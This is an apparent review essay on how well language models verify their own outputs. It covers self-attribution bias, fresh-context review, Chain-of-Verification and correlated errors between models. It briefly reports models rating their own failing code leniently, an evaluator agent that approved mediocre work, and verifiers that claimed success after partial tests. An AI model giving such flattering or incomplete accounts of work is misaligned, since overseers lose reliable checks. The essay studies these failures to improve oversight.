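Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar comparison, but this time the model was asked to check. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning and asked it to audit that reasoning and name any wrong result. In other conditions, they first repeated the claim, unchanged, in a user message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each, and kept only problems on which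 the model had left the error uncorrected when not asked for an audit.

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of these placements significantly raised the share of errors the model named. Llama-3.3-70B named none of the arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning, 60.0% after a user message repeated them, and 86.7% after the memory block repeated them. Claude Sonnet 4's share rose from 53.3% to 93.3% with either placement.

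When the researchers put the second copy of the claim in the model's own reasoning, the rate rose by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. So the improvement doesn't seem to come simply from repetition drawing attention to the claim. General warnings didn't help much either. When told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5-72B named 3.3% of the errors, compared with 16.7% after the plain request.

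The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. The models often reached the right result without mentioning that an earlier step was wrong, so the placement mainly affected whether they pointed out the error. That still matters to a reader who has already received the wrong claim and can't tell from a silent correction which statement to discard.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models have had little practice at picking out a statement in their own reasoning and rejecting it. If so, it should matter less whether the text is in the model's own turn when someone else identifies the fault. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. Four models wrote drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to use only capital letters. The researchers then proposed an edit that a program had confirmed as a fix. The model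 that wrote the draft, still in its original conversation, rejected 15.3% of these edits, while a different model in a new conversation rejected 20.4%.

With only 85 drafts, the difference could be due to chance, and a modest effect in either direction remains possible. The fresh judges also came from other model families and rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits, depending on whose drafts they judged. Still, there was no sign that the writers favored their own drafts.

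### Self-attribution bias

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how ten models grade the same work in different parts of a conversation. In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it in one reply. In the previous-turn format, the work is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline, the work is in a user turn in a new context. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the work more favorably when it appears to be the model's own earlier turn. It differs from self-preference bias, a model's preference for its own text that can appear even when authorship is hidden, because it concerns ratings of the same text.

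The clearest test used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for which a model writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. Automated tests establish whether each patch works, which provides a definite standard for checking the model's ratings. The ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 at baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This is equivalent to misranking about one in 100 pairs of a working and a failing patch at baseline, and 11 in 100 when the model rated its patch in the same reply.

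The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches, which a check needs to reject, than for working ones. Raising all the ratings equally would have kept the patches in the same order and left the AUROC unchanged. Models also generally rated their own actions as safer in their own turn than in a new context.

Every model showed the effect in at least one setting, but not in all of them. The effect was modest and inconsistent on open-ended questions, which are closer to the problem of fabricated claims than code is. The figures for code therefore shouldn't be applied to invented references.

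Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the harmfulness of code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the small blind spots of Tsui's reasoning models, because the tasks differ. Practice at correcting a slip in the middle of an answer may not make a model a stricter judge of the finished work.

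### Saying who wrote it

A prompt can imply who wrote a text by where it places the text in the conversation, or it can state the author outright. When Khullar and colleagues kept insecure code in the user's turn and changed only the statement of who wrote it, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Placing the code in the model's own turn shifted the ratings much more. In a small pilot, Guey and Bougault also found little difference between labels, with models accepting 44.3% of good edits to drafts labelled as their own and 43.5% of good edits to drafts labelled as another model's.

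However, a label can have an effect when it marks an answer as not the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it a chance to change its answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". In some conditions, it also included advice from a made-up second model. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

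Seeing the answer also made Gemma overconfident in it. Without any advice, Gemma's confidence in a hidden answer matched the level its initial confidence warranted, but its confidence in a visible answer was about 21 points too high. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, and Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

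These findings are compatible. Telling a model who wrote a text may have little effect when the text is in a user's turn, but telling it that someone else wrote a visible answer may stop it from treating that answer as one it has already committed to. This is only a plausible reading, because the experiments used different models and tasks.

### Why fixed tests flatter a self-check

Khullar and colleagues found that a model's bias in judging its own work is often weak or absent when the model didn't write the text, even if the text stands in its turn. A developer testing how well a coding model reviews its own patches can therefore miss the bias by placing patches from other sources in an assistant turn and asking the model to rate them. This method is convenient because the developer can reuse the same examples for every model.

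This matters when the developer chooses a threshold. Suppose the check flags every patch rated below 5. In the test, the model gives a failing patch from another source a 4, so the check flags it. In use, the model gives an equally bad patch of its own a 6, and the patch passes. The detection rate is then lower in use than in the test.

Khullar and colleagues illustrate the gap with an AUROC of 0.99 on fixed patches, in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, against 0.89 and 0.92 on a model's own patches. According to the plot's caption, Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the fixed-patch results, while GPT-5 rated its own code in the others. Some of the gap could therefore reflect a difference between the two raters. The fall from the baseline of 0.99 doesn't have this problem, because GPT-5 rates its own code throughout.

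Better evidence comes from a comparison in which the models rated their own and one another's patches. Ratings were higher when the patch appeared in a previous turn than in a new context, and the increase was concentrated in cases where a model rated its own patch. If the wording of the prompt had caused the increase, it should have appeared across all pairings of rater and author.

Placement can affect a model's judgment even when the examples are fixed. Tsui found large effects with planted mistakes, as did Chen and colleagues. Their models had to interrupt an answer or pick out one bad step, whereas the models on SWE-bench rated a single patch. A test therefore needs to match the intended use in its task and its source of errors.

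Khullar and colleagues say that developers who keep the conversational format should test it on the model's own output, and that moving the work to a new context is a fairly easy way to avoid the problem. The follow-up question is still tempting because it is simple to build and can cost less, since the model can reuse computation from the conversation.

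## Does a review in a fresh context catch more?

Moving a claim from the assistant's turn to the user's leaves the rest of the conversation in place. A fresh-context check also removes the rest of the conversation, including the reasoning behind the claim and any conclusion the model has already stated. Suppose a chatbot has written: "Encryption can control who reads data in the cloud. 'Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing' showed this in 2012, and its authors later extended it to hospitals." Fully checking this passage takes six steps.

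1. Extract the claims. The passage makes at least three about the paper: that it exists, that it appeared in 2012, and that its authors extended it to hospitals.
2. Make each claim self-contained. "Its authors later extended it" means nothing alone, so the title must replace the pronouns.
3. Open a new context for each claim, with no memory of past chats.
4. Withhold the original answer and its reasoning.
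5. Ask about the claim. "Did this paper appear in 2012?" repeats the claim, whereas "When did this paper appear?" makes the model produce the date again.
6. Record the verdict, with a rule for whether "I'm not sure" counts as a flag.

The main experiments change several of these steps at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the new context itself contributes.

### Snowballing

An answer can contain false claims that the model would reject if asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether the flights on a list connect two cities. All the numbers were prime, and the right answer to every other question was no. A model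 that got a question wrong could therefore support its answer only with something false, such as a factor that doesn't divide the number or a flight that isn't on the list.

Researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When they asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. They call the false factorization a snowballed hallucination because the model produced it to stay consistent with its earlier mistake.

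The mistake comes first because both models began more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no". A model does a limited amount of computation before each word, and these questions need more, so the first word is unreliable. The explanation then has to fit it. When the prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step, its average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9%.

Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-4 recognized 87% of its false supporting claims in a new session, and ChatGPT recognized 67%. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 36.9% for false factors to 96.6% for nonexistent flights. The flight question included the full list of flights, so the model could check its claim against the list. GPT-4's lowest rate was 74.3%, on the senator question, which it had to answer from memory. For instance, it had falsely claimed that Senator Willis Smith of North Carolina attended Dartmouth College, and in the new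 session it repeated the claim and added that he graduated in 1917.

These figures don't show how much the new session helped, because Zhang and colleagues report no control in which the models answered the same follow-up question in the original conversation. The follow-up was also much narrower and easier than the original question, since it concerned a single divisor rather than whether the number was prime. GPT-4 might have rejected 13 as a factor even with its earlier answer in its context.

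The study didn't measure a false alarm rate either, because it tested recognition only on claims from wrong answers. A model that said "no" to every question about divisors would have caught all the false factors. The senator questions are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-4 confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire before denying that he attended the University of Pennsylvania. But a few such examples can't replace a test on a set of true claims.

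### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, turned separate questioning into a method for revising answers. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and revises the draft to match those answers. In their example, ChatGPT includes Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked where she was born, it answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

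The experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, and varied what the model could see while it answered its own test questions. In the joint variant, the model writes the questions and answers them in a single prompt that contains the draft. In the two-step variant, the model answers all the questions in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft. The factored variant gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either.

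| Task and measure | No check | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace, share of names correct | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Wikipedia category lists, share of names correct | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Questions with several answers, F1 of the answers | 39% | 46% | not tested | 48% |
| Biographies, share of facts supported | 55.9% | 60.8% | not tested | 63.7% |

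Hiding the draft improved the result on all four tasks. This comparison is better controlled than the snowballing study because both variants use the same model and the same kind of questions. The result supports the researchers' explanation that a model tends to repeat a false claim it can see. However, on three of the four tasks, switching from no check to the joint variant helped more than then hiding the draft, so asking specific questions seems to have mattered at least as much as the fresh context. The two list tasks had only 56 and 55 test questions, so small differences between variants mean little.

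For the biographies, the researchers added a step in which the model explicitly compared each new answer with the draft. The share of supported facts rose from 63.7% to 71.4%, a larger gain than from hiding the draft. A new answer is useful only if the model detects that it contradicts the draft.

Most of the improvement came from removing false claims. Multiplying the length of the biographies by the share of supported facts gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts per biography before the check, and 8.8 and 3.5 after it. The check removed about half of the false claims and few of the true ones. It was less selective on the birthplace lists. There, the two-step variant cut the wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. If the revision only deleted names, its detection rate was 77% and its false alarm rate was 36%.

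The factored variant also did better on the category lists with open questions (22%) than with yes-or-no questions (19%). In examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with the fact stated in a yes-or-no question, whether it was right or wrong. An open question such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" avoids this because the model sees neither the draft nor the claim being checked.

### Facts the model never learned

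The birthplace task suits this method because the model can often answer a question about a single fact correctly even when it gets that fact wrong in a list. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. The method helps much less when the model also gets the individual questions wrong.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, 2026) tested a version of Chain-of-Verification in which the model answers the verification questions independently. They ran it on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models had to give molecular formulas, space groups (the symmetry classes of crystals) and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). The error rate is the share of wrong values among answers with a readable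 value.

| Claim | No check | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Space group | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The formation-energy result is corrected for a grading error. About a quarter of the revised answers used a typographic minus sign that the program misread, which made right answers look wrong.

Polat and colleagues say the effect is small because the model can't supply a value it lacks. Without a check, the error rate for formulas rose from 0% on well-known compounds to 58% on the most recent ones. When a program compared the answers with chemical databases and gave the model the reference value after a mismatch, the error rate for formulas fell to 4%. Once they had the reference value, the models corrected 80% to 97% of the flagged errors, depending on the type of claim.

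The two studies also set different tasks. A model can make a list or biography more accurate just by deleting a doubtful item, but a question about one formula calls for a single value, so the model has to find the right one or decline to answer.

In the same study, asking the model to criticize its own answer changed the formula error rate by at most one point, compared with 2.9 points for Chain-of-Verification's independent questions. Self-critique seemed to do harm on formation energies, where the models made 55 right answers wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones, and the error rate rose from 31% to 38%. But that last figure isn't corrected for the minus sign, so it isn't safe to compare it with the 29.5%.

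A check can also fail at its first step. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 got half its molecular formulas wrong, and the database check caught almost none of the errors because the model wrote the numbers as subscripts that the extraction program couldn't read.

### Cross-Context Review

Long texts such as programs and articles are harder to split into separate questions, so users often ask for a review of the whole text. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared such reviews in the original context and in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text then received five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, one function counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited OpenAI with a technical standard that Anthropic had created.

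The same model reviewed every text under four conditions, with three runs of each. A program matched the model's findings to the planted errors by location and keywords, and counted any unmatched finding as false.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | Full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, excluded |
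| Same session, second review | Full history and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |
| New context with request | Original prompt and text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| New context, text only | Text | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |

The fresh review of the text alone clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after adjusting for three comparisons), but it didn't clearly beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). It found slightly fewer of the planted errors than the single review, and its small lead in F1 came from reporting fewer things that weren't planted errors.

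These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version reported that fresh review was significantly better than all three alternatives, but it tested only the first run, in which fresh review did unusually well. Song later found that 92% of the findings from the third run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The revision excludes that run because its findings may not be unedited model output. With the run included, all three comparisons would be significant. The remaining records don't contain raw model output either, so nobody can verify them fully.

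Language also complicates the comparison, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English. A model may reason better in English, which would favor the fresh reviews. But the scoring program looked for keywords from the Korean descriptions of the errors, which would put the fresh reviews at a disadvantage. The net effect could favor either kind of review.

The second same-session review is also an odd baseline, since the model had already listed its findings once. Song didn't track individual errors between reviews, so the lower score doesn't show whether the second review missed errors the first had found or just concentrated on adding new ones. The experiment also used only one model and planted errors. The SWE-bench ratings in the previous section separated working from failing patches better in a new context, which is firmer evidence for a fresh review, though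 only for code.

An anecdote in the paper's appendix is more relevant to fabricated references. Song had a draft of the paper reviewed in separate sessions. One session found 15 errors, including numbers that differed between the abstract and the tables, but missed wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 references. A later session that focused on the references found them. Song doesn't say whether that session looked the references up, so it may not have been purely a self-check. Still, the anecdote suggests that a general request for a review can leave references unchecked even in a fresh context.

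### What should the reviewer see?

The person who sets up a fresh-context check must decide how much to give the reviewer. They could provide, for example, the text alone, the text with the original request, or the text with earlier dialogue.

Song's study directly compares fresh review of the text alone with fresh review that includes the original request. Both were in English, so the language problem doesn't arise. F1 was 28.6% without the request and 23.8% with it, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057), and in the third run the reviewer with the request did better. This is a weak reason to leave the request out, and some errors can't be detected without it. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the user asked for a 500-word summary can't object that the model wrote 900 words.

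A follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), tested whether a fresh reviewer benefits from a second round. It used the same 30 texts and 150 errors as the first study, but nearly all the reviews were in Korean, and Song improved the scoring program. The scores are therefore higher and can't be compared with those from the first study. In three of the conditions, a second reviewer in another fresh context saw the text alone, the text with follow-up questions from the first round, or the text with those questions and an author model's answers.

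| Review | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 52.9% | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| Two rounds, with questions | 59.1% | 19.7% | 29.3% |
| Two rounds, with questions and answers | 60.7% | 20.4% | 30.3% |
| Two rounds, text only | 62.0% | 16.8% | 26.3% |

The second round caught more errors, but it added many more false findings. With questions and answers, the average number of planted errors found per text rose from 2.64 to 3.03, while false findings rose from 5.23 to 8.47. Song suggests that a reviewer who must report something will invent problems once the easy errors are gone.

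The scoring exaggerates how much a second round lowers precision, because if both rounds found the same error, the program counted the repeat against precision. Ignoring repeats, the averages give an F1 of about 41% for one review, 37% for two rounds with questions and answers, and 35% for two rounds with the text alone. One review still has the highest F1, but by a smaller margin. Someone who can look up a doubtful reference in a few seconds may prefer two rounds for their higher detection rate.

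The dialogue could also distract the reviewer. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings were criticisms of the author model's answers instead of the text. Song changed the prompt to forbid this, but the average number of false findings fell only from 11.4 to 10.5. Running three fresh reviews in parallel and keeping the findings that at least two of them made was a better use of extra computation, and raised F1 to 39.3%.

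These texts were synthetic. Real users ask follow-up questions, so an answer may make sense only with the earlier turns. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, took 400 real conversations from 2023, each with two questions and two answers, and had people label the hallucinations. Six open models then judged the answers, given either only the question or, for the second answer in each conversation, the first exchange as well.

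Showing models the earlier exchange raised F1 for Qwen-3-32B from 63.9% to 64.3% and lowered it for the other five models by 1.6 to 3.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B caught 49.0% of hallucinations without the earlier exchange and 61.4% with it, but its precision fell from 54.4% to 39.5%. The scores cover all 800 answers, including the first answer in each conversation, which never had an earlier exchange to show, so the effect on the second answers was probably larger than these overall changes.

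The models were judging text from 25 other models, so this isn't a test of self-checking. The earlier dialogue also had little chance to help, because only nine of the 251 hallucinated answers contradicted their context. Most contradicted known facts or failed to address the question. The result is a reason to leave the dialogue out by default, but some claims depend on it.

### False alarms from missing context

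A model reviewing a claim in a fresh context can judge a true claim false if it is given too little information. In the snowballing study, a question such as "Is there a flight from City K to City G?" can't be answered without the list of flights, so the researchers repeated the list in every new session and left out the model's proposed route.

The missing information is often less obvious than a timetable. Polat and colleagues also checked statements about band gaps, which determine how well solids conduct electricity. Their database listed values from a type of calculation that comes out 1 to 2 electronvolts too low, while the models usually gave values from experiments. The checking program flagged 116 band gaps as wrong, but 107 were correct experimental values. Once the program accepted either kind of value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero.

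A false alarm does more damage when the model then revises its answer. In a test on physical constants, the program's reference value for one constant followed an outdated pressure convention, so the program flagged correct answers as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had answered every question correctly at first, but they changed some answers to wrong ones after these false flags. Correcting the reference value stopped this.

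A database did the checking in both cases, but a language model in a fresh context would have the same problem if it received only a number, without the method or conditions. The remedy is to include in the claim the details that determine its meaning, such as the date, unit, place and method of measurement. The claim can leave out the arguments for believing it. For example, "The band gap of this material is 1.1 electronvolts, as measured at room temperature" specifies what to check without giving the reviewer a reason to agree.

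Separating meaning from argument is harder in software, where an odd-looking decision may have a good reason that appears only in the conversation. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that dividing work among agents that write, test and review can lose such reasons at each handoff. It recommends a separate verifier mainly for results that can be tested without knowing how they were produced.

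### What developers advise

Companies that make coding agents now recommend fresh-context review as routine practice. The reviewer is usually a subagent, a second model instance that the main agent starts in a separate context window. Anthropic's guide to its coding tool Claude Code suggests giving the reviewer only the code changes and the criteria for judging them, not the reasoning behind them. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users who want an unbiased analysis to request a subagent that can't see the earlier discussion.

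*Verify in fresh context*, by the hosting company Vercel, describes a similar arrangement. The reviewer gets the specification, the changed code and a record of the commands the first agent ran. It may use that record to decide where to look, but it must rerun the checks itself in a separate environment.

These pages give much the same reason as the research, that a model that shares the context of the work also shares its assumptions. None of them reports a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Their reviewers can also run tests, which supply outside evidence, so we could infer little from their success about a model that checks a reference from memory. Anthropic includes claims and citations among the things a separate agent can verify, but gives no results for them.

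The most detailed account comes from an Anthropic engineer who built a system with one agent to plan an application, another to write it and a third to evaluate it. The engineer had noticed that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. Using a separate evaluator didn't remove this leniency. In early runs the evaluator found real problems, then decided they were minor and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments seemed reasonable, but found this much easier than making the writing agent critical of its own work.

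In one comparison, a single agent and a three-agent system each built a video-game editor, but the game worked only in the three-agent version. That version cost more than 20 times as much and also had a planner, more features and repeated rounds of testing, so the comparison can't show what the separate evaluator contributed. After the engineer moved to a newer model, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably, though it still helped with harder ones.

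A check can miss real errors or report false ones, and developers have seen both. Anthropic describes verifiers that report success after one or two tests pass, and recommends telling them to run the full set. The Claude Code guide warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and advises limiting the reviewer to problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements. The warning fits Song's finding that extra rounds of review produce mostly false findings, but neither source measures whether the narrower instruction reduces false findings without letting more real errors through.

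## Which errors survive because the reviewer is the same model?

A new context removes the conversation but doesn't change the model's parameters, so the knowledge gaps and associations that produced a false claim remain and can make the claim look plausible on review. A model may invent the title "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" because each phrase is common in real titles, and the phrases are just as familiar when it checks the title in a new session. GPT-4's claim about Senator Willis Smith's college, which it repeated and embellished when asked again, was probably an error of this kind.

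A different model has different parameters, but it may have the same gap because developers train on much of the same public text. An error can also survive because it is hard for any reviewer to spot. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by having several models judge one another's errors as well as their own.

### Accepting one's own errors

Jin and colleagues ran such a test, called VeriMap, on six small open models that take images as well as text. The models answered questions from five medical datasets, such as which organ a scan shows or where an abnormality lies, and then each model judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, with rates from 46% for Phi-4 to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. They accepted about 81% of their right answers, so their balanced accuracy was only about 55%.

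To measure own-error dependence, the researchers then had every model judge all 20,394 wrong answers from the six models, without telling it which model wrote each one. Even after the researchers adjusted for leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the reviewer had written it.

Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a reviewer accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, its odds of accepting them are 1. If its odds were 2.3 times as high for its own wrong answers, it would accept 70% of them, and if they were 8.5 times as high, it would accept 89%.

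The effect also appeared for right answers. In a smaller set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right ones. The average difference of 7 points between these two gaps is unlikely to be due to chance, though it varied widely between models and was reversed for two of them.

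We would expect this pattern if the reviewer works out the answer again and accepts whatever matches, since a model tends to agree with itself whether it is right or wrong. A preference for its own style could also contribute, but the study doesn't establish how much.

Jin and colleagues tested the first explanation by hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. Under a stricter rescoring of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were right. Most of these errors therefore didn't depend on the model seeing its earlier answer.

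Some of the repetition may come from the temperature setting. The researchers ran at least one of their re-solving tests at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt. Still, the result shows that hiding the draft has limits. Hiding it helped in Chain-of-Verification, where the model answered narrower questions, but here the model had to answer the original question again.

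### MirageCheck

Solving the problem again often repeats the error, so a useful check has to give the model a different question. Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, rechecks the answers a plain check has accepted. It uses the same model throughout, with a fresh context for each step.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer, which supplies a rival.
2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. If one answer puts fluid in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be "Which side is the fluid on?"
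3. In the Measure step, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what the image shows.
4. In the Bind step, the model reads that record beside the two answers in random order and picks the answer it supports. The original answer stands only if the model picks it.

The rival answer decides what to look at but doesn't count as a vote. Averaged over the five datasets, the main methods compare as follows:

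| Check | False acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fresh-context check | 72.9% | 55.5% |
| Solve again, then compare | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| Describe the image, then judge | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 61.2% |

The paper's breakdown by model gives somewhat different averages, with false acceptance at 71.0% for the plain check and 44.8% for MirageCheck. In both sets of averages, false acceptance falls a lot, but balanced accuracy rises by only about five points because MirageCheck also rejects more right answers. On the PMC-VQA dataset, its false alarm rate was 31.4%, compared with 14.8% for the plain check.

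MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy on PMC-VQA from 56.4% to 64.2%. Withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered it to 55.3%, so the gain didn't come simply from stricter reviewing. The method takes about nine model calls per answer. When Jin and colleagues also used it to guide revisions over five rounds, accuracy stayed at about 41%, whereas revisions guided by the plain check lowered it to 38.6%.

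The acceptance rates probably don't carry over to other models and tasks, because these models are small and medical images seem unusually hard to check. In a sample comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on general images than on medical ones. Own-error dependence is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in all six models and any model that reviews its own answer uses the same parameters to answer and to review. Its size in large text-only models is still unknown.

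The remedy is harder to transfer because it relies on evidence in the image. In a side experiment, the researchers asked models whether a marked region lay, for example, left or right of an image's midpoint. Correct verdicts rose from 48.3% to 57.3% of attempts when the prompt included the region's horizontal position, which settles the question. They fell to 44.3% when it included the vertical position, which is equally true but doesn't help answer it. With an invented title, the model has nothing comparable to measure. It could contrast two possible authors of a paper, but it would have to choose between them using the same memory that produced the title.

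### The mathematics of repeated checks

If a claim must pass three independent checks, and every error has the same 30% chance of passing each one, an error survives all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

But some errors are much easier to catch than others. Take 100 errors, of which 30 always pass and 70 never do. A single check misses 30%, and so do three checks or a hundred. In general, let q be the probability that a check passes a particular error. The chance that k checks all pass a randomly chosen error is E[q^k], the average of q^k over all errors. It isn't (E[q])^k, which first averages q and then raises the result to the power k. For two checks,

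E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q),

so any variation between errors makes survival more likely than the simple calculation suggests.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens between the extremes of equal and all-or-nothing probabilities. A convenient way to describe the spread is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the mean is 0.3 and most errors lie near one end or the other, so that the checks nearly always catch them or nearly always miss them. The formula for three checks is then

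E[q³] = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × (a + 2)/(a + b + 2) = 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.767 ≈ 0.15.

Each factor is the chance that an error passes the next check, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. That chance rises from 30% to 65% to 77% because the earlier checks remove the easy errors and leave the ones the reviewer tends to miss.

| Number of checks | Errors that survive if all have q = 0.3 | Errors that survive with Beta(0.3, 0.7) |
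|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6.6% |

The Beta distribution is only an illustration, and Han tests the theory on simulated data. But checking each error twice is enough to estimate how strongly the checks are correlated, and the correlation is 0.5 for the distribution in the table. Han stresses that the errors used for this estimate must be the model's own, not planted ones.

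Repeating the check cannot remove errors that the reviewer always accepts. Suppose the reviewer always accepts two of the 20 fabricated claims in the earlier set of 100. Even if unlimited checks removed the other 18 and kept all 80 true claims, two of the remaining 82 would be false.

Repeating a check also discards more true claims, because each check can wrongly reject one. Han shows that extra checks can eventually lower the share of true claims among those that pass, even when a single check is useful. This happens if the claims that nearly always pass include fewer true ones than false ones.

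*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated checking with longer reasoning on real solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-20B judged each step of a solution. When it was set to reason briefly, taking a majority vote over as many as 16 attempts brought no meaningful improvement. Letting it reason at length raised its score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect ones, from 59.7% to 70.9%. A majority vote is less strict than requiring every check to pass, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the attempts share.

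### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If the errors come from one model's parameters, a different model should make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

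| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

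Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract unrelated models too. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. But a reviewer faces the same difficulty whatever the cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, this method overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. The overstatement was often larger for models from the same company as the grading model.

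Shared errors also limit what a panel of models can do. On a test of Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models supplied about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas with independent errors all nine would have been wrong on fewer than 0.1%.

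Different models seldom invent the same reference, because they can choose among countless titles, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave several models the same prompts and looked up the titles they cited. Of the titles cited by only one model, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more.

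How often models invent the same thing depends on what they are making up. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that, in the programming language Rust, 55% of invented modules (named units of code) came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of other inventions. Two models are more likely to invent the same short, obvious-sounding module name than the same full title with authors and a year.

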